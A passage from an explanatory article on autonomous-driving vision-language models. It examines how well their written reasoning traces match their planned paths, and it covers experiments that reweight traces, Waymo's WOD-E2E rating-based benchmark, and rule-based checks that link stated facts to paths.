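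The researchers then corrupted the traces of the Alpamayo models by raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. At a temperature of 1.5, the traces became strings of unrelated words, symbols and code. Agreement between text and path fell sharply, but the quality of the paths fell much less. The part of the model that produces the path can use the images directly, so it can largely bypass the text. In OneVL, the text cannot affect the path because both come from an earlier internal step.

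Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, found a stronger effect in Alpamayo 1.5. At each step in generating a path, they calculated the direction the model would take with the trace (d₁) and without it (d₀). They then used

d₀ + w × (d₁ − d₀)

A weight w of 0 removes the trace's influence, 1 leaves the model unchanged and 2 doubles the influence. Removing the influence reduced the plans' error relative to recorded drives by 3.3%, and halving it reduced the error by 10.3%. The trace therefore contained useful information, but the model relied on it too much. In one scene, the trace included an instruction to change lanes where the road did not allow it, and the planned path followed that instruction.

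They also let the model drive through 300 simulated scenes. Without the trace, it passed 243 and caused 21 collisions. The unchanged model passed 252 and caused 13. A controller that adjusted the weight at every step passed 262 and caused 7. Each scene was run only once, so chance could account for differences of this size, but the results don't support simply discarding the reasoning.

### What the comparison can miss

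The scenes in KITScenes are recordings, so they do not change in response to the model's plan. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing scenes in which the car mainly has to respond to its surroundings.

The classifier is a more serious concern for the driving models. The researchers asked the general and robotics models to choose a command from the list for each period. The driving models wrote in their usual style, which might not mention steering or separate the first three seconds from the last two, but the classifier still assigned the nearest command.

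The low agreement figures for the Alpamayo models may partly reflect how these models write. In one of the study's checks, the researchers also accepted the classifier's second choice, and agreement rose by 11 percentage points for Alpamayo 2 but by only 3 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Bends can cause false mismatches too, because the thresholds define steering relative to the car's initial heading. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a car at 50 km/h moves more than 4 metres sideways in three seconds just by staying in its lane. That counts as steering left or right, even if the plan in the trace is to stay in the lane.

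The general models in the study were also small, fast versions, and they saw only the current image from the front camera. Larger models might do better, but they also have difficulty turning good judgement into movement. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four leading models drive a real Toyota Corolla slowly around cones in a car park. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, but no other attempt by any model got past the halfway point.

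### Waymo's benchmark

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* uses human ratings to test planning in rare scenes. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, 1,505 of them for testing. Its categories cover several situations in which Waymo's cars have failed, including flooded roads, emergency vehicles blocking the road and uniformed people directing traffic.

For each scene, raters find the moment when a critical event first becomes visible. They then choose three computer-generated paths, at least one of which must be acceptable. Each path starts with 10 points, and raters deduct two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

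A model's path gets a rater's full score if it stays close enough to the rated path after three and five seconds. At 11 metres per second or more, the tolerance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* explains that the lengthwise tolerance is generous because cameras judge depth poorly. If the path is d times the tolerance away, and d is greater than 1, its score is

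rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

The minimum score is 4. A path that misses one rated 10 by 1.4 times the tolerance at both times already falls to that minimum, so it scores no better than a path that drives into a flood. But the ratings capture something that distance alone misses. When Waymo replayed the rated paths in a simulator with reacting traffic, the rating-based score in *WOD-E2E* matched the simulator's best path 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the distance error.

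The highest published test scores are close together.

| System | Text before the path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | Reasoning trace | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | None | 8.110 |
| DriveMA | A short stated action | 8.079 |

GGDriver (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains no language model. For each candidate path, it re-examines the parts of the images that the path crosses, which helps it notice small objects in the way. It scores only 0.025 points below the leader, so a system can score near the top of this benchmark without written reasoning.

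A model can also average 8.1 despite serious failures, for example by planning perfectly in about 69% of scenes and scoring the minimum in the other 31%. Scores are lower on the hand-picked hard scenes that Waymo calls "Spotlight". The smaller version of DriveMA scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on these, according to Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *DriveMA*.

The two benchmarks' scores are not comparable, even though both go up to 10. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 4.69 on KITScenes and, without the controller, 8.24 on the Waymo scenes that Seo and Joa held back for comparison. Seo and Joa had adapted the model to Waymo's cameras and vehicle, whereas Wagner and colleagues ran it without further training on their scenes. KITScenes also gives more detailed instructions, and Waymo's benchmark does not check whether the path agrees with the text.

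### A car that notices a hazard and drives on

The Waymo car in San Antonio that detected floodwater and drove into it looks like an example of this gap between recognizing a hazard and avoiding it. Nothing published shows that the car wrote a reasoning trace, so the cause may have been different. But the experiment shows that a model can describe a hazard correctly and still plan a path into it. Neither asking a model about floods nor reading its traces without checking its planned paths would reveal that fault.

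The gap also affects which improvement would help more. Suppose a model recognises 95% of deep floods and decides to stop each time, but its path matches that decision only 56% of the time, the average rate for Alpamayo 2's stated actions. If it never stops for any other reason, it stops for 53% of the floods. Raising recognition to 99% would increase that to 55%, while keeping recognition at 95% and raising the match rate to 90% would increase it to 86%.

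Training can close much of the gap between a model's stated action and its planned path. Zheng and colleagues describe a model whose stated action at a green light was to accelerate, but whose planned path kept the car almost still. They added a reward for paths that match the stated action, and agreement rose from 88.5% to 98.8%. The benchmark score rose only from 8.009 to 8.052, because a path can match a poor decision.

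Engineers can also make the link explicit with a rule. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model list facts such as the colour of the traffic light and the length of clear road ahead. A separate program then removed any candidate path that contradicted them, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light. This raised the planner's score on a hard benchmark by 2.4 points out of 100. The advantage over a control that ignored the facts was statistically uncertain, so part of the gain may have come from just changing the path. With perfectly accurate facts, the advantage over a similar control was 3.6 points and statistically clear.

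The rule therefore depends on correct facts, and the model missed about a third of the red lights in real images. When Jain and colleagues changed a stronger planner only by limiting how far the car could travel, its score rose by 0.3 points on the hard benchmark but fell by 2.0 on a more ordinary one. The limit helped mainly in scenes where the original planner had failed. It gave no extra benefit in rare types of scene, where the model's facts were also less accurate.
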